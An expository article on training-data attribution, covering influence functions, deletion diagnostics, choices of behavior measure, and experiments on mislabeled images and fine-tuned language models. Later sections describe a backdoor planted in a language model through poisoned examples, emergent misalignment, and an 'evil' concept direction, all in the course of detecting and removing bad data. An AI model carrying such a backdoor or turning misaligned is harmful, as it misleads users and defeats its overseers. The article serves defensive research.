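# The Counterfactual Questions Behind Training-Data Attribution

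## What training-data attribution asks

Training-data attribution scores training examples, or groups of them, by how they contribute to a trained machine-learning model's behavior. Engineers use the scores to find mislabeled or poisoned data and to explain individual predictions, and some researchers use them to put a value on data. Most scores estimate how the model would behave if its training data had been different.

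A *training set* is the collection of examples a model learns from, such as labeled photographs or passages of text. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and a large language model has billions of them. The *loss* measures how badly the model does on an example, and training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the training set is low. For neural networks, this happens in many small steps. Each step computes the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increased, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. *Retraining from scratch* means returning to the initial parameters and training again on changed data. A *query* is an input, or an input together with an output, for which someone wants to explain the model's behavior.

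A very small case has all of these pieces. Let the training set be four numbers, 2, 4, 6 and 12, and let the model's only parameter be their mean, 6. If the loss on an example is the squared distance between the example and the parameter, the mean gives the lowest average loss, so taking the mean is a complete training procedure. To retrain the model, we take the mean of the changed list.

The simplest question about either kind of model is how some measured behavior would change if one example were removed and the model retrained. This change is the example's *leave-one-out effect*. For the 12 in the list above, it is the difference between 6 and the mean of the other three numbers. For one photograph in a set of a million, measuring it requires a second training run on the remaining 999,999, and measuring it for every photograph takes a million such runs. Much of the field consists of methods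 for avoiding this retraining, but they often measure something other than the leave-one-out effect.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

Statisticians studied the influence of single observations long before neural networks made the subject computationally demanding. Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) examined the first derivative of an estimator, a rule such as "take the mean" that turns data into an estimate. Boos and Serfling describe the resulting "influence curve" as a measure of one observation's influence on the error of the estimate. The curve gives the rate at which the estimate changes as a small amount of weight shifts to an observation at a given value, without removing any observations from the data.

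Deletion came in with regression diagnostics. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed refitting a regression with one data point deleted and measuring how far the estimated coefficients move, relative to the statistical uncertainty of the original fit:

$$D_i=\frac{(\hat\beta_{(-i)}-\hat\beta)^\top X^\top X\,(\hat\beta_{(-i)}-\hat\beta)}{p\,s^2}=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{V(\hat Y_i)}{V(R_i)}$$

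Here $\hat\beta$ holds the coefficients fitted to the full data, $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ those fitted without point $i$, $X$ the inputs, $p$ the number of coefficients and $s^2$ the estimated error variance. On the right, $t_i$ measures how far the point lies from the fitted line, and the ratio of variances measures how strongly its position among the inputs lets it affect the fit. The right-hand side uses only quantities from the full fit, so we can compute the exact effect of deleting each point without refitting, which we can't do for neural networks.

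Cook tried the measure on American economic data for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual after he adjusted for its expected spread, but deleting it mattered little compared with deleting 1951, which moved the coefficients to the edge of a 35 percent confidence region. An unusual example therefore need not be an influential one. When he introduced the deletion diagnostic, Cook also noted that influence depends on the quantity of interest. His formula measures influence on the whole set of coefficients, so he supplied a generalized version for analysts who care about something else, such as the predicted value at one particular input.

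The two traditions did not merge smoothly. Cook (1986) described his deletion measures of 1977 and 1979 as schemes that give each case either full weight or none, and remarked that the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for such diagnostics. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of competing quantities and argued that three of them, with some graphs, were enough.

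*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique into modern machine learning. Koh and Liang asked how a model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point", and used a derivative to estimate this leave-one-out effect without retraining. If the training objective is the average loss over $n$ examples, removing one example lowers its weight by $1/n$, so the estimate is the rate of change per unit of weight, multiplied by $-1/n$. They tested it on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

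They also ran the check on a small neural network, using the 100 most influential points. For this check, they continued training from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps rather than retraining from scratch. Both comparisons are called leave-one-out retraining, but the counterfactual for the network is a run in which the point is removed after the initial training, not before it.

### Behavior, intervention and training process

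Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give this kind of slippage a formal treatment. In their account a question about influence has three parts. The *behavior measure* $B$ is the single number read off the model for a query, for instance its loss. The *intervention* $\mathcal P_k$ is the imagined change to training example $k$ or to its weight. The *training process* $\mathcal T$ is the procedure that turns the changed data into a changed model. Together they make up a specification $\mathcal S=(B,\mathcal P,\mathcal T)$, and the influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is

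$$I_{\mathcal S}(q,k)=\mathbb E\!\left[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}})-B(q;\theta_{\mathcal D})\right].$$

Here $\theta_{\mathcal D}$ are the parameters of the actual model, trained on the data set $\mathcal D$, and $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ are the parameters of the counterfactual model that $\mathcal T$ produces under the intervention. The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over any randomness in training or evaluation, such as the order of examples.

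A positive value means that the intervention raises the behavior measure. If the intervention is removal and the measure is the model's confidence in an answer, an example that supports the answer gets a negative value, because removing it lowers confidence. If the measure is loss instead, the sign flips. Papers follow different sign conventions, and Li and colleagues reverse signs where needed to make methods comparable.

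In the four-number case, the influence of the 12 is undefined until we choose a behavior measure, an intervention and a training process. The behavior measure might be the mean or its squared distance from a fifth number. The intervention might delete the 12 or replace it with another value. The training process might take the mean of the new list, or start at the old value of 6 and move only part of the way toward the new mean.

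*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different set of three components: the model behavior, the training entity and the influence measure. The training entity can be a single word-piece, an example, a group of examples or an entire domain, a range that matters when the question concerns a publisher's whole archive. The influence measure is a family of methods, so it covers both the quantity sought and the way of computing it. The division by Li and colleagues is more useful for comparing methods because it separates the exact quantity, which they call the *estimand*, from the method that approximates it, which they call the *estimator*.

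Two attribution methods can rank the same training examples differently for two reasons. They may have different estimands (*specification mismatch*), in which case both rankings may be correct. Or they may share an estimand, and at least one estimates it inaccurately (*approximation error*). The disagreement alone does not show which reason applies. Li and colleagues argue that researchers have commonly blamed approximation error when specification mismatch was a more fundamental cause.

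### The question behind each common method

Li and colleagues sort five families of methods by the specification that each implies.

| Method | Behavior measure | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Linear readout at the query | Add an auxiliary loss | One update step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Give the example more weight | One update step |
| Trajectory methods | Query loss | Give the example more weight | Sum over stages of training |
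| Influence functions | Query loss | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimize locally |
| Leave-one-out | Any query behavior | Remove the example | Retrain |

Three of these families share an algebraic form. To a first approximation, each computes

$$-\nabla_\theta B(q)^\top\,\mathcal R\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_k),$$

where $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_k)$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $z_k$, $\nabla_\theta B(q)$ is the gradient of the behavior measure, and $\mathcal R$ describes how the parameters respond when training pushes on them. For gradient similarity, $\mathcal R$ is just the size of one step. The score is high when a step that improves the training example would also move the query's behavior. Trajectory methods, of which TracIn is the best known, add up such products over checkpoints saved during training. For influence functions, $\mathcal R$ is the inverse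 of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for the resistance that the other examples put up. Leave-one-out needs no such approximation, since it compares two finished models.

Three of the rows list "query loss" by convention. The algebra works with any behavior measure that has a gradient.

Feature similarity fits the scheme less naturally because it doesn't involve removing or reweighting training data. These methods compare the model's internal representation $\phi$ of the query with its representation of a training input, and score the pair by the inner product $\langle\phi(q),\phi(x_k)\rangle$. Li and colleagues show that this score equals an exact influence, up to a constant, for a specially constructed question. The question is how much the output at the query changes if we freeze the representation, put a linear readout on top, and take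 one step that raises the readout on $x_k$. The result is correct, but the auxiliary loss behind that step is designed only to produce it and doesn't use the training example's label. A photograph of a cat therefore gets the same score whether it is labeled "cat" or "truck". Few people looking for labeling errors would choose that question, and in Li and colleagues' noisy-label tests, similarity scores did hardly better than random selection.

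### Changing one part at a time

To separate the two sources of disagreement, Li and colleagues needed a model whose counterfactual quantities they could compute precisely. They used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. With a penalty on large parameters, this model has a single best solution, and they trained it until the gradient was nearly zero. Each run had 20,000 training examples, 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidate examples to rank, and they repeated the runs with three random seeds.

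They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. The table also gives the overlap between the top 5 percent of each ranking, since users of attribution mostly look at the top.

| Part varied | Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ | Top-5% overlap |
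|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behavior | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| Behavior | Query loss and query logit | 0.408 | 0.792 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 |
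| Training process | One step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.384 |

The behavior rows all use the same intervention and the same training process, a single update step, and Li and colleagues evaluate each measure exactly after that step. A *logit* is the raw score that the model gives a class before it converts scores to probabilities. The *hard margin* is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the *soft margin* is a smoothed version that rises whenever the loss falls. The loss and logit rankings differ substantially, with a $\tau$ of 0.408, which means that they order roughly three pairs in ten differently. A training example from another class can change the loss by raising that class's logit, while barely changing the logit of the correct class.

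Loss and soft margin agree perfectly because, after a change of sign, one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Any two measures related this way put counterfactual models in the same order, so they produce the same rankings. This argument assumes one counterfactual model per example. When training is random, the definition calls for an average over many models, and agreement is no longer guaranteed because the order can depend on whether the function is applied before or after averaging.

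The conclusion that removing and reweighting "generally define different influence quantities" is stronger than the intervention rows support. If the objective averages the loss over 20,000 examples, each one has a weight of 0.00005. Adding a weight of 0.00001 is then equivalent to adding a fifth of a copy, and at that weight the two methods rank examples almost identically. Adding 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies. For this model, then, the rankings differ mainly when the added weight is very large. Even at the smallest weight, however, the two computations agreed on the sign of an example's effect in only 78 percent of cases.

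The training process causes by far the largest disagreement. Taking five steps instead of one hardly changes the ranking, but letting the model reach a new optimum produces a ranking almost unrelated to the one-step ranking. The inverse-Hessian response in this comparison is a linear approximation with a damping term that stabilizes the calculation. Damping makes the response more like that of a plain gradient step, so the comparison probably understates the gap.

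Li and colleagues then held the specification fixed and examined approximation error alone. When the behavior was loss or hard margin, a first-order estimate of a single update ranked examples less accurately as the step grew. The estimate stayed accurate for the logit, which is a linear function of the parameters in this model. Inverse-Hessian scores also diverged from exact re-optimization as the added weight increased. Better computation can fix this kind of error, but it cannot make the one-step ranking match the re-optimized one.

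A second experiment used a small convolutional network, which has no single best solution, on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten classes. Changing the behavior measure or the training process gave a similar pattern to before, with a $\tau$ of 0.501 between loss and logit and 0.058 between one step and the inverse-Hessian response. Agreement between interventions was much lower than before, with a $\tau$ of −0.052 and 0.060 for extra weights of 0.001 and 0.1. This last result is hard to interpret, which makes the FashionMNIST results the cleaner evidence. The two interventions agreed in sign for only 5 and 11 percent of examples, far below chance. One possible explanation is that further optimization of an unfinished network shifts the query loss in the same direction whichever example is changed, and that this shift outweighs the effect of the example itself.

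### Testing methods against retrained models

Exact references of this kind are out of reach for large networks, and a common substitute is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. The tester draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it, retrains a model on each subset and records the behavior measure for a query. The attribution method under test predicts the same numbers by adding up its scores $\tau_i$ for the examples in each subset:

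$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{B(q;\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the models matches the actual order. Averaging over queries gives the method's overall score, and 100 to 500 retrained models are usually enough to estimate it. The LDS has a specification of its own: the intervention leaves out a large random part of the data at once, and the training process is retraining. A method can therefore score poorly because it approximates badly or because it estimates something else.

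Park and colleagues also proposed TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear model built from its gradients and compresses those gradients by random projection. In *TRAK* they reported that it matched the accuracy of methods that require thousands of trained models while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) traces TRAK's approximation error to three steps. Replacing the network with a linear model introduces substantial error, but highly influential examples still stand out. A shortcut for the leave-one-out calculation inside that linear model adds almost no error. The random projection can add serious error, and with too few projected dimensions TRAK may fail to identify the influential examples. The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, and neural networks often have more.

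Attribution methods can also be checked against the known origin of the training data. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data whose pretraining examples are all synthetic, so the researchers know which mechanism generated each one. They tested whether an attribution method selects data from the mechanism that matches a behavior, and separately whether retraining without the selected data changes that behavior. The ranking of the estimators reversed between the two tests. The paper treats a match in origin as supporting evidence about where the scores concentrate, and relies on retraining to establish whether the selected data affect the behavior.

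## What is measured: loss, prediction or behavior

Most attribution methods take the loss on the query as their behavior measure by default. Li and colleagues observe that users often don't check whether it captures the behavior they care about. For a classifier, the common alternatives are all functions of the logits. Let $f_c$ be the logit of class $c$, and let $y$ be the class we want to explain, usually the correct one. The model gives class $y$ the probability $p=e^{f_y}/\sum_c e^{f_c}$, and the usual measures are

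$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{loss} &= -\log p\\
\text{logit} &= f_y\\
\text{hard margin} &= f_y-\max_{c\neq y}f_c\\
\text{soft margin} &= f_y-\log\sum_{c\neq y}e^{f_c}
\end{aligned}
$$

This loss is the *cross-entropy*, which is low when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The soft margin compares $f_y$ with a smoothed total of the other classes' scores. It equals the *log-odds* of class $y$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because $e^{f_y}$ divided by the sum over the other classes is $p/(1-p)$. A language model makes the same calculation at every position in a text, with the tokens of its vocabulary (words or pieces of words) as the classes.

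Suppose that a model looks at a photograph of a cat and gives logits of 2 to "cat", 1 to "dog" and 0 to "truck". Retraining on different data might change those logits in any of these ways:

| Change in the logits | Loss | Log-odds | Hard margin | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Truck" rises by 1 | +0.14 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cat" falls by 1 | +0.45 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All three rise by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

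The logit does not depend on the other classes, so it does not reflect the growing competition from "truck". It also changes in the last row, even though every probability stays the same. The hard margin depends only on the strongest competitor, so "truck" would affect it only after overtaking "dog". Loss and log-odds depend only on the competitors' total probability, so neither can distinguish a model that confuses cats with dogs from one that confuses cats with trucks.

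### Loss and prediction in the four-number example

Removing a training example can change a model's prediction without changing its loss. A model that predicts the mean of its training data predicts 6 when trained on 2, 4, 6 and 12. If the query's target is 5 and the loss is $(\theta-5)^2$, where $\theta$ is the prediction, the loss is 1. Removing the 12 changes the prediction to 4, but the loss is still 1. The leave-one-out effect of the 12 is therefore −2 if we measure the prediction and 0 if we measure the loss.

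An influence function gives a third answer. The mean moves by $12-6=6$ per unit of extra weight on the 12, and removing it takes away a weight of $1/4$, so the estimated change in the prediction is −1.5. The loss has a slope of $2(6-5)=2$ at the current prediction, so the estimated change in loss is $2\times(-1.5)=-3$. That would bring the loss from 1 to −2, but a squared error cannot be negative.

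| Example removed | Prediction, exact change | Prediction, linear estimate | Loss, exact change | Loss, linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.33 | +1 | +4.44 | +2 |
| 4 | +0.67 | +0.5 | +1.78 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | −3 |

The error for the 12 comes mostly from approximating the loss with a straight line. If we put the estimated prediction of 4.5 into the true loss function, we get a loss of 0.25, a change of −0.75. If we instead use the exact change in the prediction but keep the straight line, we get a change of −4, which is further from the truth than −3. A better estimate of how the model changes can therefore produce a worse estimate of how its loss changes. With a target of 6, the slope would be zero and every example would get a score of zero, although removing the 12 would raise the loss from 0 to 4.

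The 12 moves this prediction most, but the 2 does the most to reduce the error on this query, because the error grows most without it.

### When a new measure changes the ranking

The squared loss falls as the prediction approaches the target and rises again once the prediction passes it, so the two measures can disagree about the 12. Measures that always rise together, such as log-odds and negative loss, can't disagree in this way on a single query because they put the counterfactual models in the same order.

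The agreement can fail once we average over queries. Suppose a model has log-odds of 0 on query 1 and 4 on query 2, or probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98. Removing example A lowers only the log-odds on query 1, by 1, while removing example B lowers only those on query 2, by 2.

| Example removed | Average change in log-odds | Average change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | +0.31 |
| B | −1.0 | +0.05 |

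B ranks first by log-odds, but A ranks first by loss. The two measures would agree on either query alone. The same reversal can happen within a single language model response, because the loss is averaged over the response's tokens.

Li and colleagues warn that a first-order approximation may also make two such measures rank examples slightly differently. If one measure is $B$ and the other is $g(B)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, then by the chain rule the gradient of the second is $g'(B)\,\nabla B$. For one query and one set of parameters, changing the measure therefore multiplies every example's score by the same number, and if that number is positive, only rounding can alter the order. TracIn, however, adds up scores from several checkpoints, and $g'(B)$ can differ greatly between them. An example that matters early in training can then rank first under one measure and second under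 the other.

### What the loss gradient does to confident predictions

For loss and log-odds, the multiplier has a simple form. Write $o=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds. Solving for $p$ gives $p=1/(1+e^{-o})$, so the loss is $L=-\log p=\log(1+e^{-o})$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{do}=-\frac{e^{-o}}{1+e^{-o}}=-(1-p),$$

and the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta L=(1-p)\,(-\nabla_\theta o).$$

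The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the target output. This factor is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 at $p=0.99$.

A loss-based query gives very little weight to confidently predicted tokens. Take a response with 49 tokens of explanation, each predicted with probability 0.7, and one answer token predicted with probability 0.98. If the log-odds gradients are all about the same size, each token's weight is one minus its probability, so the answer token supplies 0.02 out of a total weight of 14.72, or about 0.14 percent. A user who wanted to trace the answer to training examples would get a ranking based almost entirely on the explanation.

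A large change in the data can have a large effect on the loss even when the gradient is small. If removing a group of examples lowers the log-odds of a token from 4.6 to −1.4, its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.2 and the loss rises by about 1.6. The linear estimate multiplies the size of the initial gradient by the change in log-odds, which gives only $0.01\times6=0.06$.

Whether the shrinking is a fault depends on the question. It makes sense to pass over tokens the model already predicts well when the goal is to reduce errors. But if someone wants to know which data made the model so sure of a false claim, the loss gives little weight to the tokens that matter. The identity also applies to the training example's own gradient, but the factor isn't optional there, because training follows the loss gradient.

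### Finding mislabeled images

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice. They gave wrong labels to a fifth of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, trained an image classifier on all 45,000, and kept another 5,000 correctly labeled photographs as a trusted set. Each method ranked the training images by their estimated harm to the model's behavior on the trusted set, measured by loss, the correct class's logit or the hard margin.

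The main score is the *area under the precision–recall curve* (AUPRC), where precision is the share of flagged images that are mislabeled. A random ranking scores about 0.2 here. LiSSA computes influence functions iteratively. The last column shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the top 10 percent of each ranking and retraining.

| Method | Measure | AUPRC | Precision in top 1% | Precision in top 10% | Accuracy change |
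|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss | 0.401 | 0.843 | 0.511 | +0.62 |
| Gradient similarity | Logit | 0.345 | 0.995 | 0.389 | −0.45 |
| Gradient similarity | Hard margin | 0.402 | 0.899 | 0.514 | +0.24 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 0.810 | 0.537 | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Logit | 0.602 | 0.970 | 0.831 | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | 0.902 | 0.704 | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 0.964 | 0.651 | +1.40 |
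| LiSSA | Logit | 0.421 | 0.995 | 0.492 | +0.11 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | 0.992 | 0.781 | +2.21 |
| Random | None | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.197 | −1.67 |

Replacing loss with the logit raises TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 and lowers LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421, so which method looks better depends on the measure. The logit was the best measure for TracIn at all five noise rates, from 5 to 40 percent, and in all four network designs. LiSSA was less dependable, and on one design, MobileNetV2, it stayed close to random with every measure.

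The identity suggests one possible reason for TracIn's result. As the model grows more confident about a trusted image, the loss gives later checkpoints less weight through a factor that the logit and the hard margin don't have. The experiment can't settle whether this is the reason because it left out the log-odds, which differ from the loss only in that factor.

The best measure also depends on how many images someone can inspect. With LiSSA, the logit is an excellent choice for an engineer who will check 450 images, since 99.5 percent of the images in its top 1 percent are mislabeled, but it is the worst of the three measures for one who will check 4,500.

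The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the detection scores. Removing a random 1 percent of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 10 percent lowered it by 1.7. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results at 1 percent to the unstable extreme of the score distribution, but that can't explain the drop after random removal, which doesn't use scores. Something else seems to have shifted accuracy by a point or two, perhaps a difference between the original and repeated training runs. Comparing methods at the same removal size is therefore safer than relying on the absolute gains, and TracIn's advantage with the logit is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

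### Corrupted answers, corrupted explanations and a backdoor

Different training examples may be responsible for different parts of a language model's response. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with written explanations. Of 5,000 training examples, 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation taken from a different question. In one example with a wrong answer, the explanation correctly concludes that a car key is 2 inches long, but the answer that follows is the letter for 2 feet.

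One study compared four measures: the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation alone, the logit of the answer token, and that token's margin over the strongest competing choice. For finding wrong answers, the answer logit and margin reached an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the attribution method, while the explanation loss scored 0.11 to 0.13, about what random selection would give. For finding swapped explanations, the explanation loss did better. With gradient similarity, it scored 0.596, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin. The whole-response loss also found swapped explanations more easily than wrong answers, as we would expect when the loss is averaged over one answer token and a long explanation.

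This experiment also qualifies the poor results of feature similarity, which uses neither the training label nor the behavior measure. When Li and colleagues added both to a similarity score, its AUPRC for wrong answers rose from 0.100 to 0.984, but neither addition was enough alone.

The third test used a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular phrase appears. The 500 poisoned examples taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in one kind of context. Another 500 examples paired the trigger in a harmless context with correct answers. After training, the backdoor worked on 80.9 percent of the prompts meant to activate it.

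| Measure used with TracIn | AUPRC | Poisoned examples among the 500 removed | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation loss | 0.104 | 11% | 79.5% |
| Whole-response loss | 0.481 | 50% | 56.3% |
| Answer margin | 0.782 | 75% | 5.1% |
| Answer logit | 0.872 | 84% | 5.3% |

Removing all 500 poisoned examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.0 percent, so using the answer logit or margin worked almost as well as knowing exactly which examples were poisoned. The whole-response result varied widely between the three training runs. A suitable measure was not enough on its own, since gradient similarity and TRAK also used the answer logit but found less than a quarter of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor remained.

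The choice of query mattered as much as the formula. When Li and colleagues kept the trigger but asked about the correct answer instead of the wrong one, the AUPRC of TracIn with the answer logit fell from 0.872 to 0.061, below the chance level of about 0.1. This is presumably because poisoned examples push the model away from the correct answer, so they rank at the bottom.

The results on two other models support the same conclusion, although on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor was weaker, the answer logit reached only 0.464. The main limit of these tests is that the researchers had planted the fault and knew whether to look at the answer or the explanation, which an engineer investigating an unexplained failure may not know.

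### Preferences between two sentences

Often no single answer captures the behavior. For example, a model that has learned English grammar should, in general, give grammatical sentences higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Linguists test this with *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The natural measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability. But accuracy doesn't work with an influence function, because each pair counts as either right or wrong, so a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the accuracy unchanged.

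Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, replaced accuracy with a smooth measure. For a grammatical sentence $x^+$ and an ungrammatical one $x^-$, they took the difference in log-probability as the margin $m$ and defined the loss

$$\ell_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{pair}}=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m,$$

where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. This is the earlier identity with $\sigma(m)$ in place of $p$. Pairs on which the model already has a strong, correct preference contribute little, and pairs that it gets wrong or barely right dominate. Dai and colleagues wanted this weighting because it targets weak grammatical preferences. Since their measure averages over hundreds of pairs, it can rank training sentences differently from the average margin.

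The researchers trained five small language models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences, set aside those that directly contained the construction, and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained the models without the selected sentences and tested them on pairs not used in the ranking. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

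Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for every phenomenon in all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points relative to the original models, while removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by a median of 0.3. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test pairs lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones did.

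In the five phenomena with enough sentences that directly contained the construction, removing 60,000 of them also did less damage than removing indirect sentences. The comparison is uneven because Dai and colleagues drew the direct sentences at random but selected the indirect ones by influence.

The largest drops tended to come from phenomena that the models had hardly learned. On one kind of question, the original models were right 31 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases, removal may only have shifted the models' preferences among the sentence templates that generated the test pairs. The margin also doesn't show whether the model would ever write either sentence. The check required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU hours, even though the models were far smaller than those in commercial use.

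### Responses scored by a judge

Minimal pairs require someone to write the right and wrong versions in advance. For a trait such as hostility, it is easier to let the model respond and then score what it writes. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source library for attribution, provide a way to turn such scores into a gradient. The user samples several responses, called *rollouts*, to a prompt, and a second language model scores each one for the trait. The library combines the scores using a policy-gradient loss, a tool from reinforcement learning. In its usual form, the gradient for $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to a prompt $x$ is

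$$\nabla_\theta B=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average score in the group. Up to a constant factor, this estimates how the average score would change as the parameters move, even though the judge's scoring has no gradient of its own.

If four responses score 90, 10, 10 and 10, the average is 30 and their weights are +60, −20, −20 and −20. The method then credits the trait to training examples that make the first response more likely relative to the others. If all four score 90, every weight is zero and the query has no gradient. The method therefore needs responses whose scores differ, and it can't attribute misbehavior that is the same in every response. With few rollouts, the estimate is also noisy, and any bias in the judge becomes part of the behavior measure.

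*Bergson* reports no measurements of its own for this procedure, but cites a 2025 workshop paper by Jaburi and colleagues on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. According to Quirke and colleagues, filtering the training data by these attributions reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, lists Jaburi's paper as a withdrawn conference submission. The withdrawal doesn't show that the result is wrong, but there is still little evidence for judge-scored attribution.

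The policy-gradient loss changes only the query's gradient, so the rest of the calculation is as accurate as before. Quirke and colleagues measured accuracy for ordinary loss queries on GPT-2, a small language model, using 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.983, compared with 0.257 for EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions that takes a practical amount of compute.

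Another of their experiments shows why the units of a measure matter. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model partly on biosecurity text and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed tokens at random. The first increase is 21 times the second, but if the loss is the cross-entropy of the correct answer, it lowers that answer's typical probability by only about 6 percent. We can't tell from the loss alone how many questions the model would start getting wrong.

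### Directions inside the model

A behavior measure can also come from the model's internal state. At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and some directions in that space correspond roughly to concepts or traits. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, took such a direction $\mathbf v$ for a trait such as "evil" and measured how strongly the activations $a_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ point along it:

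$$B(x)=\langle \mathbf v,\,a_\ell(x)\rangle .$$

They replaced the gradient of the query's loss, which an influence function normally uses, with the gradient of this number to make the method less sensitive to wording. In one case, the query was a fine-tuned model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while the leading groups with the "evil" direction as the measure were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

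Kowal and colleagues then removed parts of the calculation to save time. *Projection difference* measures how much further the training response points along $\mathbf v$ than the model's own response to the same prompt. The *vector filter* omits the model's response and scores the training example by its own activations:

| Method | Score for a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$ | Time for 1,000 examples |
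|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect of its training weight on $\langle\mathbf v,a_\ell\rangle$ at the query | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | $\langle\mathbf v,\,a_\ell(x,y)-a_\ell(x,y')\rangle$, where $y'$ is the model's own response | 142 s |
| Vector filter | $\langle\mathbf v,\,a_\ell(x,y)\rangle$ | 57 s |

The two scores that need less compute are presented as approximations to the full one, but each approximation discards part of the counterfactual. The vector filter does not account for how training would change the model. A training example can align strongly with $\mathbf v$ and teach the model nothing, because the model already writes such text.

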